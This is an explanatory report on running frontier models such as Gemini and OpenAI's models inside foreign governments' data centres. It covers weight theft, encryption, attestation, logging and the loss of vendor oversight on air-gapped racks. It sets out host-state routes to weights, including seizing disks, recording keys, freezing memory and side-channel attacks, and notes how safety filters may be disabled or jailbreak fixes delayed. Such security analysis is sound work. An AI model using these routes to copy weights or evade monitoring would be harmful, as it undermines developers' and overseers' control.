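# On-premises and sovereign-cloud deployment of frontier AI models for foreign governments

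## What it means to run a frontier model inside another country

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its day, such as Google's Gemini or the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. Its developer, the company that made it, normally runs it in data centres that the developer or a cloud provider controls, and customers send in their questions over the internet. Many governments dislike this arrangement because their files leave the country, foreign staff run the machines, and a foreign government can order the service to stop. Developers and cloud companies have responded by selling versions that run on hardware inside the customer's country, sometimes on racks with no outside connection. The host state is the government of the country where the hardware is located, and it may also be the customer. The operator is whoever runs the machines day to day, whether the developer, a cloud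 company, a local firm or the customer.

### What sits on the machine

Suppose an official at a justice ministry uploads a forty-page case file and asks a model for a one-page summary. Software on the server splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The chips combine these tokens with the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that together determine which word comes next, and produce the summary word by word. Running a finished model to answer a query is called inference. Training is the earlier and far more expensive work of computing the weights from huge quantities of text, though the term also covers later rounds that change them.

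Model weights are worth stealing because training a frontier model costs far more than running it. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cite reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. They put inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Both models are old now, but the gap between the two costs matters more than the exact figures. A thief who copies the weights avoids paying for the research, data and training. He still needs chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into, though the RAND team thought he might infer that from the weights themselves. His copy then runs without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

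This problem arises only with closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights secret and sell access. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so guarding one copy would not keep them secret.

The ministry also creates data by using the model. The serving software keeps logs of prompts, answers, users and system events, so the logs here would hold the names of defendants, the text of the summaries and the identity of the official who asked for them. If the summaries are clumsy, the ministry may also pay for fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on, say, several thousand old files paired with summaries its lawyers approved. Fine-tuning leaves behind the tuning data, test results, an adapter (a small file of weight changes that the software loads on top of the original model) and sometimes a merged model with the changes folded in. The logs and tuning data are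 the ministry's secrets and the original weights are the developer's, but an adapter is hard to assign to either because it derives from the ministry's files and does little without the developer's weights.

### Four arrangements

Where these things are kept, and who can access them, depends on the contract. A sovereign cloud is cloud computing sold with guarantees about which country's law, staff or machines control it. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), sorts the sovereign clouds of Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) into three tiers. The tiers describe cloud services in general, so the presence of a Tier 2 cloud in a country doesn't prove that a frontier model runs on it. HAI has received money from all three companies, and one of the brief's co-authors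 consults for Google, though the conclusions don't flatter the industry.

The table sets those tiers beside a simpler arrangement that falls below them. It gives the usual answers, and individual contracts differ.

| Arrangement | Who owns the hardware | Who employs the staff | Who holds the encryption keys | Whose courts can give orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote service, data stored locally (no tier) | Developer or its cloud provider; the chips running the model may stand abroad | Developer or cloud provider | Usually the provider | The provider's home country; the host state for the local storage |
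| Local data centre run by the developer or its cloud partner (Tier 1) | Usually the cloud provider | The cloud provider | The provider, or the customer where the product allows it | Both the host state and the provider's home country |
| Cloud run by a local company (Tier 2) | Usually the local company | The local company | The local company or the customer | Mainly the host state |
| Air-gapped rack on government premises (Tier 3) | Customer, local contractor or vendor | Customer or a cleared local contractor | Usually the customer | The host state |

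When a ministry uses a remote service, its files may be stored in the country but still cross the border each time an official asks for a summary. The vendor has promised data residency (storage in the country) but not inference residency (running the model there). Meinhardt and colleagues required evidence of control over processing as well as storage before they counted a product in Tier 1. They left out AWS's ordinary regional services, although the reason they gave was that AWS had not marketed them as sovereignty products. Remote service is safer for the developer because no model weights enter the country, and the host state can seize only what is stored there.

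At Tier 1, the model's weights enter the country, but the cloud provider still owns and operates the machines and adds software controls. Microsoft's version lets customers hold their encryption keys outside Microsoft's cloud and withdraw access at any time. This protects stored files, but the chips need a file's readable text to summarise it, so the key must be used during inference. Confidential computing aims to narrow that gap by keeping data and code encrypted in memory so that the operator cannot read them. Such sites can be large and can train models as well as answer queries. Meinhardt and colleagues describe the data centres in OpenAI's Stargate project, whose first major foreign partner was the United Arab Emirates, as typically large clusters of chips for both purposes.

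Tier 1 also leaves the provider answerable to its home government. The American CLOUD Act obliges a provider to preserve or disclose customer content in its possession, custody or control. The software vendor VIDIZMO explains in a guide for buyers that legal reach depends on who the provider is, not only on where the hardware is. Microsoft and AWS have promised to fight any order to suspend their European services and to pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of European privacy law. Meinhardt and colleagues read these promises as an admission that the legal exposure remains, which seems right, since a company beyond the reach of American orders would have little reason to make such promises.

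Tier 2 is meant to remove that legal exposure by changing who runs the cloud. In France, S3NS, which the defence group Thales controls, runs a cloud built on Google's technology, and Bleu, a joint venture of French telecom and IT firms, does the same with Microsoft's. An American court can still give orders to Google, but S3NS manages administrative access to the machines. AWS instead owns its European Sovereign Cloud outright through German subsidiaries and staffs it only with residents of the European Union. Meinhardt and colleagues still place it in Tier 2, but note that it gives less legal protection than a partner-owned cloud. Changing who runs the cloud also means that people who answer to the host state would hold a copy of the developer's weights.

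An air-gapped system has no network connection to the internet or to the vendor. Google sells Gemini in this form, and other vendors offer their own disconnected clouds. Meinhardt and colleagues did not map Tier 3 by country because so much of it is secret, but they mention systems that the local firm DNeX operates in Malaysia and AWS infrastructure for British intelligence agencies. They also doubt that some of the air gaps are complete, and older evidence supports that doubt. Many secret and top-secret networks automatically test for accidental internet connections, and one expert told the RAND team that such networks produced about 300 unintended communications a year. A security firm's survey, which RAND also cites, found 17 families of malware that had crossed air gaps on USB devices over 15 years.

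### What a host state can do that a hacker cannot

Nevo and colleagues also proposed the scale the field now uses to rate how well a system protects its weights. A system at security level 1 (SL1) can probably stop amateurs, SL2 most opportunistic professionals, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 most standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies, and SL5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024 the RAND team judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. A first revision of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026.

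RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model independently, among the settings that need protection. But most of its analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign country that steals in secret. It warns that organisations will have a significantly harder time where intelligence services have a history of using state power within their own borders. A model running on servers inside a foreign ministry can be an extreme case of this. A developer that has reached security level 3 or 4 (SL3 or SL4) at home has therefore not shown that its model is equally secure abroad.

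The host state's most obvious advantage is physical access to the hardware. One measure RAND suggests for SL3 lets researchers run any code they like on the server that stores the weights, but limits the server's output to 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate a thief would get about 3.5 gigabytes in a year, or roughly 0.35% of a one-terabyte model. The limit works only if all data has to leave through that channel, and someone with physical access can take the disks. Encryption makes the disks less useful, but a patient attacker could, for example, install a device that records the key when a legitimate user next logs in, or freeze a memory chip with liquid nitrogen so that its contents survive a restart. The state can also use force. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint.

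A host state can usually order the operator to give it access instead of sending soldiers. RAND's list of attacks includes access approved by an organisation's own leaders, and its example comes from a democracy. Around 2000, the FBI used a system called Carnivore to monitor internet traffic under court authorisation. A host state can impose similar duties through a licence or a secret directive. In Tier 2, the local company shields a ministry from American courts, but the company has no such protection from its own government.

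Any intelligence service can try to recruit staff, but a service operating abroad has to do so covertly and at some risk. It may train a candidate for years before he applies for the job. At a Tier 3 site, the host state often decides who gets a security clearance, and the technicians and their families are subject to its police and tax authorities. RAND notes that a recruiter can also lie about whom he works for, so an employee who would never betray the vendor to a spy may do a favour for someone posing as an auditor.

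A host state can also exploit its control over deliveries and power. According to press accounts that RAND cites, the sabotage of Iran's Natanz nuclear plant with the Stuxnet virus required several front companies and attacks on five suppliers, largely to get one mechanic inside. A host state has easier access, since it can hold a crate of replacement chips at customs and find out what happens to broken disks on their way out. Control of the building and its electricity supply matters because computers leak information through their power use and radio emissions. Many experts think this leakage is far too slow for stealing terabytes of weights, but a decryption key is tiny, and researchers have extracted such keys from outside a room with equipment that cost $3,000.

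A host government that is able to steal a model may still have reason not to. It would get only one version, and if the theft were discovered, it would probably lose updates, support and every later model. This is a strong deterrent for a government that wants continuing access to frontier models. The deterrent is weaker when the developer can observe less of the site, because copying the weights leaves the original in place and the theft could go unnoticed.

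### Two directions of exposure

The developer and the host state therefore worry about the same hardware for opposite reasons. The developer fears losing its model to the host state, and it may also lose know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes know-how as harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people, and a short conversation can give some of it away.

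The customer fears that its data will reach the developer or the developer's government, and that the same government will cut off its access to the model. The second fear grew in 2026, when Washington blocked access to Fable, a model from the American developer Anthropic. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, by researchers from Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment who held a workshop on the subject that June, reports that the main reaction abroad was alarm about an American "kill switch", with less attention to the dangerous capabilities the episode had revealed.

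Guards and locked doors protect both the ministry and the developer from third parties, but other precautions shift risk from one to the other. An air gap stops the vendor from reading the ministry's case files or switching off its service. It also stops the developer from monitoring for the flood of odd queries that can signal an attempt to copy the model, and from suspending the account responsible. RAND recommends both measures from SL3 upwards. When customer-held keys cover the logs, the vendor cannot read them, so they are useless to both American prosecutors and the vendor's own security team. Using cleared local staff also involves a tradeoff, because it reassures the ministry but worries the developer.

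Confidential computing could in principle hide the ministry's files from the developer and the developer's weights from the ministry on the same chip. But the two sides still have to agree on who checks the chip's attestation, a signed report of the hardware and software it is running, before anyone releases a key to it. If the developer checks it, the ministry's service depends on the developer's consent. If the ministry checks it on a rack with no outside connection, the developer has to trust the same party it is trying to protect its weights from.

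## Gemini on Google's disconnected racks

Google sells Gemini for use on a customer's own premises through Google Distributed Cloud (GDC), a product line that packages Google's public cloud software to run elsewhere. GDC has two main versions. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes the air-gapped version as a fully disconnected system on hardware that Google supplies, and the connected version as software that Google manages on the customer's own hardware. Gemini runs on both, but their safeguards differ so much that a claim about one often doesn't hold for the other.

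### What Google has released, and to whom

Google announced on 9 April 2025 that it would bring Gemini to customers' own premises. In *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, Shirodkar (2025) promised a public preview in the third quarter of that year, on servers with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. According to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*, Gemini would be the first proprietary frontier model that customers could run on-premises. Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer this for their latest models at the time. Shirodkar also wrote that Gemini was already available on Google's air-gapped product, which the US government had authorised for Secret and Top Secret missions. He gave no details, but some American agencies may have had the model before other customers could order it.

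On 27 August 2025, Google declared Gemini generally available on air-gapped systems and opened a preview for connected ones, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). General availability means customers can buy a finished product, while a preview is still on trial. Google said in a note to its Chinese-language announcement that the release would proceed in stages by country and had not yet reached Taiwan.

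Google named five early customers, three of them agencies of the Singapore government. The Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies (CSIT) works on national security, GovTech builds digital services for the state, and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency (HTX) supplies technology to the police and other public safety services. The other two were KDDI, a Japanese telecom company, and Liquid C2, which sells cloud and cybersecurity services. DataCenterNews Asia Pacific reported that the three Singapore agencies would be among the first to get Gemini on the air-gapped version.

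CSIT seems to have been the most closely involved. Its deputy chief executive said the agency had helped plan the air-gapped product and test its deployment, and that it looked forward to building AI agents for national security missions. In other statements that Google published, HTX's head of AI described what Gemini on GDC would allow his agency to do, and GovTech's chief executive praised Google's support for the public sector without mentioning Gemini. These statements don't show what the agencies later put into service. The clearest account of a system in use came from a private company, Samsung SDS. In April 2026 its chief executive told Google that Gemini on GDC was helping to predict equipment failures in its factories, but he didn't say which version his company used.

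In August 2025 Google offered Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The current models are less clear. In April 2026 Sambi referred to "the latest Gemini Flash models" without giving a version number. Google Cloud's technical documentation for the connected product lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts about 128,000 tokens at a time. As late as June 2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) had only one entry, for the public preview of 3 September 2025. A buyer therefore can't assume that the model on the rack is the one Google currently sells in its own cloud.

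NVIDIA was still calling Gemini on Blackwell chips in GDC a preview in April 2026, eight months after Google had declared the air-gapped version finished. The preview label probably applies only to the connected version. Sambi said on 22 April that the Flash models were now in preview on Blackwell for connected customers, in addition to Google's existing support for air-gapped ones.

Google's public manual for the air-gapped system has no page on Gemini. In June 2026 Google Cloud's *Available Generative AI models* listed only two embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search it by meaning. The manual's table of contents for version 1.16.1, updated in July, covers translation, speech recognition and text embeddings, but not Gemini. Google may reserve its Gemini pages for customers, since it already restricts a page on encryption keys to "approved operating partners".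 Cirrascale, a cloud company that resells the product, advertises Gemini for fully air-gapped sites. The product almost certainly exists as described, but there is little public evidence of how many disconnected racks run it.

A contract for Google's air-gapped cloud doesn't by itself show that the customer runs Gemini, which limits what one can infer from the British, German and NATO contracts. Google Cloud's datasheet *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks* lists databases, translation, text recognition and speech recognition among the standard services, but not Gemini. A government can buy the racks without running a frontier model on them.

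### How a model gets onto the rack

Google surveys the site's space, power, cooling and connections, then draws up a design. A hardware company ships complete racks to the building. The racks can't download software, so it has to be brought in separately. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, a technician downloads it from Google on a machine with internet access, copies it to a portable drive, carries the drive to the site and uploads the files. The technician then computes a checksum, a short fingerprint of each file, and compares it with the one Google supplied. A match is good evidence that the file arrived intact, but the check doesn't prevent anyone from keeping a copy.

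Google does not say in that guide whether Gemini's weights travel on the same drive. They could instead arrive on disks that the hardware company installs before delivery. Either way, a customer who later wants a newer model will need someone to bring it in on a physical medium, unless Google replaces the rack.

Judging from the connected version, a drive of ordinary size could hold the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash. One deployment of that version consists of a single Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, for a total of about 1.1 terabytes. The weights almost certainly fit in that memory, since the chips need them there to answer quickly. The server also has six data disks of more than 15 terabytes each, and any one of them could store the weights many times over.

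Once the files are on the rack, the storage system encrypts them. Google Cloud's *Encryption at rest* describes two layers for ordinary storage volumes. The disks encrypt everything written to them, and the software encrypts each volume again with its own key. A hardware security module, which is a separate tamper-resistant device, stores both sets of keys and uses them on request. Someone who steals a disk gets unreadable data. When an authorised server starts up, the module makes the keys available and the server reads the files normally.

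That guide covers customer content, such as stored files and disk snapshots, and does not discuss model weights. Google lets the customer's platform administrators monitor, audit and delete the encryption keys, and recommends deleting them as a way to destroy data when a customer leaves. This arrangement is well suited to protecting a ministry's case files from thieves, but it would not protect Gemini from the ministry, whose own administrators could ask the system to unlock the volume. To keep the weights from its customer, Google needs a further protection that those administrators cannot remove.

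Updates follow the same path as the original software. Google released version 1.16.2 of the air-gapped system on 27 July 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.16.2 release notes* (2026), and then issued a hotfix, a small package that repairs particular faults. An operator downloads the package outside the air gap and loads it on the rack by command. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.16.2 hotfixes* mentions a new option that loads only the parts that have changed, which saves time when all data has to be carried in on a drive. In August 2025 Google promised Gemini customers "zero-touch" updates. This is plausible for a connected server, but an air-gapped rack needs an operator to load each update.

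The contract determines who operates the system. *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, a Google Cloud product page that survives in a June 2025 copy on an unofficial mirror, lists three options: Google runs the system, a trusted partner runs it, or the two share the work. The customer can set requirements for the operators' citizenship and security clearances. Google named four partners for this role: Clarence in Luxembourg, Gulf Edge in Thailand, T-Systems in Germany and World Wide Technology in the United States. None of the three options lists the customer as an operator, although Google writes elsewhere that the product lets customers "host, control, and manage" the infrastructure themselves. The customer's administrators probably handle users, projects and keys while the operator keeps the machines and underlying software running.

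Google would have the closest view of its model if its own staff operated the racks, but they would be working in the customer's building, perhaps under clearances that the host state can withdraw. When a partner such as T-Systems operates them, Google has a contract with the partner but no employees on site. Google has not published which arrangement its Singapore customers chose.

### What Google and NVIDIA say the chips protect

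Disk encryption no longer protects the model once the server loads it into memory. From then on, confidential computing has to protect it, which Google advertises for both the main processors and the AI chips.

Google's claim for the connected product is more explicit. Google runs Gemini inside confidential virtual machines, which are software computers whose memory the processor encrypts so that the surrounding system cannot read it. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*, these machines, together with Intel's attestation technology, protect "model weights and prompt data in use", which covers both Google's secrets and the customer's. This is the only one of Google's public claims for GDC that names the weights as something the technology protects.

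Google was less specific about GDC as a whole in August 2025. It wrote that the platform supports Intel TDX, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory, and NVIDIA's confidential computing on the AI chips, to protect sensitive data from tampering and leaks. Shirodkar quoted an NVIDIA vice-president making a still broader claim, that Blackwell and confidential computing together enhance "privacy and security". MediaPost, a trade publication, reported second-hand that NVIDIA's technology also secures sensitive code in the Gemini models.

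These statements could be true of a site where the feature exists but nobody has turned it on, because "supports" describes what the hardware can do. Google says that the models in its connected product do run in confidential machines, but it has made no equally plain public statement about Gemini on an air-gapped rack.

The air-gapped system cannot use the online check that Google requires before it trusts a connected server with Gemini. Software on the connected server produces an attestation, and a service checks it over the internet. For this check, Google Cloud requires the customer to subscribe to an Intel certificate service and give Google the access keys. The check then continues as a heartbeat, a regular exchange of signals between the server and Google.

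Google could control access to the model weights on a disconnected rack in several ways. It could install a module on site that checks the chips and releases a key for the weights only if the chips pass. It could have a trusted employee enter the key at each restart. Or it could rely on the storage encryption and the contract, with no separate key for the weights. To extract the weights, the host state would have to defeat the hardware if Google used a local module, but would need only an administrator's cooperation if Google relied on storage encryption and the contract. Google has not said publicly which method it uses. Even the best of these designs depends on memory encryption withstanding an attacker with physical access to the chips, and the physical-attack experiments described later cast doubt on that.

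### An inventory of the site

The table covers an air-gapped installation running Gemini. "By design" means access the system is supposed to allow. "With physical access" means what someone who controls the building, or works for the government that controls it, might reach by bypassing the design.

| Item | Who can read it by design | Who could read it with physical access | What Google has disclosed |
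|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Only the serving software, if confidential computing is on | Anyone who copies the delivery medium and can decrypt it; anyone who controls the disks and their keys; possibly someone who attacks the memory | Protection in use for the connected version; no description for the air-gapped one |
| Encryption keys | The security module holds them; customer administrators can audit and delete them | Whoever controls the module can make it decrypt, even without extracting a key | Detailed for customer content; nothing on keys for the weights |
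| Serving software | The operator, who loads it | Anyone with the drive or the unlocked disks | Delivery and updates; not whether Gemini's code is encrypted |
| Safety filters | Depends on whether they run inside the protected machine | The same people as for the serving software | That filters exist; not who can change them or switch them off |
| Prompts and answers | The users, and staff whom the customer authorises | The operator or the host state, at points where the text is outside the protected machine | Encryption in storage; protection in use for the connected version |
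| Logs | Customer administrators, and any outside monitoring system they choose | The operator or the host state, if they have the keys | Types of log and adjustable retention; not whether they include full prompts |
| Search index of the customer's files | The customer's search software and authorised users | The same people as for the original files | How the feature works, and encryption for stored data |
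| Tuning data and tuned models | The customer, for models it tunes itself | The operator or the host state | No Gemini tuning described; tools for other models |

People use the term "safety filters" for two things. Some of Gemini's restraint comes from training, so it is part of the weights and is delivered with them. Google also advertises separate tools that screen out harmful content and enforce an organisation's own policies. An operator may be able to adjust or remove these, since a tool that enforces the customer's policy has to accept the customer's settings. Google doesn't say publicly how far that control extends.

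Logging is probably the most sensitive item for the ministry. Google Cloud offers operational logs, audit logs, alerts, and a connection to an outside security monitoring system, and lets the customer decide how long to keep the records. In April 2026 Sambi also announced an AI gateway that directs queries to different models and logs every call for compliance. He did not say whether a record includes the text of the prompt or only the time, the user and the model. Logging the text would create a second copy of the ministry's secrets that auditors, rather than case officers, can read.

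The search index comes from Google's preferred way of adapting Gemini to a customer. Shirodkar recommends retrieval-augmented generation instead of fine-tuning, and presents it as removing the need to tune or retrain. In this method, software looks up relevant documents and places them in the prompt. At the justice ministry, an embedding model would convert each passage of the old case files into a list of numbers, and a database would store the lists. When an official asked about a precedent, the system would find the closest passages and give them to Gemini with the question. Gemini's weights don't change, so there is no tuned copy to steal or argue over, but the system concentrates the ministry's files in one searchable place.

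The connected product is even more limited. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, it gives customers two functions, one to converse with the model and one to list the available models. Neither lets a customer change or export Gemini.

Customers can still fine-tune models on a GDC site, because they can run models other than Gemini there. Google provides its open-weight Gemma models and lets customers install any open or custom model on rented blocks of AI chips. The air-gapped racks also include Vertex AI Workbench, which Google describes as a tool for developing models from start to finish. A ministry could tune Gemma on its case files and keep all the resulting files without exposing any of Google's secrets.

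Google has published pages of detail on how it protects the customer's data, but only one line on how it protects its own model. The model may still be well protected, since these documents are written for customers and a developer has good reason not to publish its defences against the people who will host the machine. But anyone outside Google has to take the security of the weights on an air-gapped rack on trust, and the published claims are not detailed enough to place it on RAND's scale of security levels.

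### What Google loses when there is no link

Google keeps strong control over Gemini on a connected server. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the confidential machines shut down and stay down until it returns. A customer who pulls the network cable loses Gemini within the hour, and presumably so does one whom Google refuses to verify. This protects Google against a host state that wants to isolate the machine and study it. For the host state, it is the "kill switch" that alarmed foreign governments in 2026, and either a decision in Washington or a cut undersea cable would trigger it.

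Google has no such control over the air-gapped version through the network. The company advertises that this version can stay disconnected "in perpetuity", and its services run without contact with Google. Billing also takes place on site, and Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* warns buyers that their consumption will not appear in Google's normal console. Someone therefore has to report usage to Google another way before it can send an accurate bill.

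Google also can't see misuse, because the customer controls the logs that would reveal it. A ministry can catch an official who uses Gemini against the rules, but if the ministry itself breaks Google's terms as a matter of policy, it may go undetected unless Google's staff operate the site and are willing to report it.

Google also cannot revoke access remotely. If it ended support, a working rack would keep running, but its model would become outdated and nobody would repair its faults. For a government that mainly fears a sudden loss of service, this gradual decline is a large improvement. It also means that Google's strongest response to a serious breach, ending support, may take months to have a serious effect.

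The same delay occurs in ordinary operation when a filter is flawed. If researchers discovered a phrase that gets Gemini to ignore its safety rules, Google could change the filter in its public cloud and every customer there would have the fix. For an air-gapped site, Google has to build a package, which the operator then has to learn about, download, carry in and install. According to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.16.1 hotfixes*, hotfixes for that version are not cumulative, so an operator who skips one does not get its repairs with the next. Google also publishes separate hotfixes for versions 1.14, 1.15 and 1.16, which suggests that several versions are in use at once. Customers need not upgrade on the day a fix appears, although their contracts may set a deadline.

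A licence that expired unless Google renewed it would give Google back some control. The operator would have to bring in a new licence file every few months, and Google could decline to issue one. Google mentions no such mechanism in its datasheet, product page or encryption guide for the air-gapped system. The promise of perpetual disconnection concerns the network and doesn't rule out a licence with an end date, and the contracts and restricted manuals could well provide for one. It is therefore unclear whether Gemini on an air-gapped rack ever stops working by itself, and a buyer should get the answer in writing.

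The connected version has one published expiry period, which applies to the service-account keys used to obtain credentials for Gemini. They stop working after 14 days. Google lists this as a known issue of the preview, and the customer can generate a new key. The expiry inconveniences administrators but gives Google far less power than the heartbeat does.

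## OpenAI for Countries and the Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi

Through its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI offers to run its models for foreign governments in data centres that are in the partner country but connected to OpenAI's own systems. This differs from Google's air-gapped deployments, in which Google gives up contact with its model. The programme's first partner was the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where a group of companies is building a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi.

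### What the programme sells

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries on 7 May 2025 as an extension of Stargate, its project to build data centres in the United States (OpenAI, 2025). It offered to help governments build data centres in their own countries, provide their citizens with a version of ChatGPT adapted to the local language and culture, and set up a national start-up fund with local and OpenAI money. In return, partner countries would invest in the wider Stargate project. OpenAI wanted ten projects in the first phase.

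By June 2026, Meinhardt and colleagues had found 18 initiatives under way. About half involved Stargate, six dealt only with education, and one, in Australia, was an investment in computing outside Stargate. A country that lacks capital may offer data instead, as Iceland did in a partnership to preserve its language. These initiatives do not necessarily place OpenAI's weights in the partner country, because a school programme needs no local servers and a Stargate agreement may describe a site not yet built. OpenAI for Germany relies on other companies' clouds, which the next section covers.

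The partners get access to OpenAI's models but do not own them. They can adapt ChatGPT to local needs, in some cases with local data, but Meinhardt and colleagues note that the partners cannot inspect or modify the underlying system. OpenAI argues that most countries could not realistically build their own frontier models. Schwartz (2025), in *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*, quotes the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon: "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering."

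This arrangement suits a developer that wants to guard its weights, because no partner acquires a right to a copy. If OpenAI withdrew, the partner country could run an open-weight model on any chips it had paid for, but its ministries would lose the service they had learned to use. By July 2026 OpenAI had shelved Stargate UK on its own initiative and had begun to distance itself from its Norwegian project and some sites in the United States. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that it was either retreating from building infrastructure or trying to look financially disciplined before selling shares to the public. Foreign governments that worry about a "kill switch" usually have in mind an order from Washington, but Britain apparently lost its project for commercial reasons, without such an order.

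### Who builds and runs the Abu Dhabi site

OpenAI announced the UAE project later in May 2025, a week after President Trump visited the country. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* names five partners: the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, the American cloud company Oracle, the chip designer NVIDIA, the network equipment maker Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. They planned a 1-gigawatt cluster of chips, with the first 200 megawatts to start in 2026. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the building's other power use, the first phase would hold around 100,000 chips, compared with eight in the Google server described above.

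The cluster is part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

It is not clear how much of the site is running. *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* (October 2026), in the newspaper El Colombiano, describes the first 200 megawatts as nearly finished and quotes an executive of a state-owned AI company saying that work "never stopped". On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services as Abu Dhabi* still listed that capacity as expected during 2026. Some machines may have started earlier, since the technology site tbreak wrote in August that the cluster was coming online in phases.

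According to Benin Web TV's *Émirats : le projet IA de 5 GW revu après les frappes iraniennes*, G42 builds the cluster and operates it with OpenAI and Oracle. None of the partners has said publicly who owns the chips, who employs the technicians or who guards the site. The UAE's national security adviser controls G42, according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In Meinhardt and colleagues' tiers, the site resembles Tier 1, since American companies help to run the machines. But G42 is closer to the UAE's security apparatus than a Tier 2 operator such as S3NS is to France's.

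War has increased the state's involvement in the project. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video that presented Stargate UAE as a possible target. The project is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where US troops are stationed, according to NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*, which summarises the Reuters report. The authorities are likely to spread the 5-gigawatt campus over a network of sites around the country. They are considering missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls for the most sensitive data, including military information. Construction of the first phase is expected to continue as before.

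These defences would protect the developer's weights from Iran but make them harder to protect from the UAE. Interceptors and jammers need crews, who would presumably come from the Emirati armed forces. A dispersed network also has more entrances, more repair staff and more cables between buildings than a single campus. If a missile hit a data hall, fire crews and soldiers would be the first people inside, even if they were not on OpenAI's list of approved staff.

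### Inference, training or both

Every use OpenAI advertises for the site is a form of inference. It wants to supply tools to the UAE's government, energy, healthcare, education and transport sectors, and to make the UAE the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. But it has not promised that the site won't be used to train models.

The evidence for training at the Abu Dhabi site is indirect. Meinhardt and colleagues remark that Stargate clusters typically serve both training and inference, but they are describing the programme in general. The chips would allow training, since a cluster that can answer millions of queries can also train a model if the network between the chips is fast enough. However, OpenAI lists keeping "the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America" among the programme's principles. This suggests that its largest training runs will stay in the United States,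 though smaller ones, such as fine-tuning or a later round of reinforcement learning, could still take place in Abu Dhabi.

Customers currently seem unable to fine-tune OpenAI's models on Emirati hardware. OpenAI's developer documentation from late November 2026 lists only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models for fine-tuning with data residency, and OpenAI runs none of these in the UAE. If that list is complete, the site holds finished models and customers' queries, but no adapters trained on a ministry's files. A later section discusses whether such a site is easier to secure than one that trains models.

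### Which models answer queries inside the country

OpenAI offered local data storage in the UAE before it offered local models there. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI offers UAE data residency for enterprise customers* reported in November 2025 that customers could keep their data in Microsoft's data centres in the UAE, and that OpenAI might later use its own infrastructure there. VentureBeat's *OpenAI now lets enterprises choose where to host their data* pointed out that the offer covered only data at rest.

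That changed in August 2026. tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* reported that eligible organisations could have their queries processed on chips inside the country, an option OpenAI otherwise offered only in the United States and Europe. It also reported that only GPT-5.2 was available, not the newer GPT-5.6 family, and that some processing could still leave the region.

OpenAI has since largely lifted the first limit. At the end of August, its help page *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* listed only GPT-5.2 as available, a model whose version label dates it to December 2025. By 30 October OpenAI was offering GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, one member of the GPT-5.6 family, and in late November it extended the offer to the whole family in ChatGPT. The documentation for developers who connect their own software to the models was slightly behind at that point and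 listed GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2.

OpenAI lists no GPT-6 model for processing in the UAE, and it restricts GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra to American and European data residency. Customers in the UAE therefore get recent models but not the newest. This lag has some security value, since a thief would get a model that OpenAI has already surpassed. The lag shrank considerably between August and November.

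The second limit remains, because OpenAI guarantees the location of the GPUs that run the model but not of the ordinary processors around them. If the justice ministry in the earlier example were Emirati and uploaded its forty-page case file as a PDF, OpenAI might extract the text on a computer outside the UAE, send it to a GPU inside the UAE for the summary, and handle the login and usage statistics in a third location. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* opens by stating that model execution stays "entirely within national borders". This is accurate for the GPUs, but a ministry might take it to mean that its file never leaves the UAE.

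When developers send requests to the American or European service, OpenAI says it has the network encryption removed inside the region. It makes no such statement about the UAE service, so requests may become readable abroad before they reach Abu Dhabi. OpenAI tells customers who need stricter controls to ask about its plans, which it is still developing.

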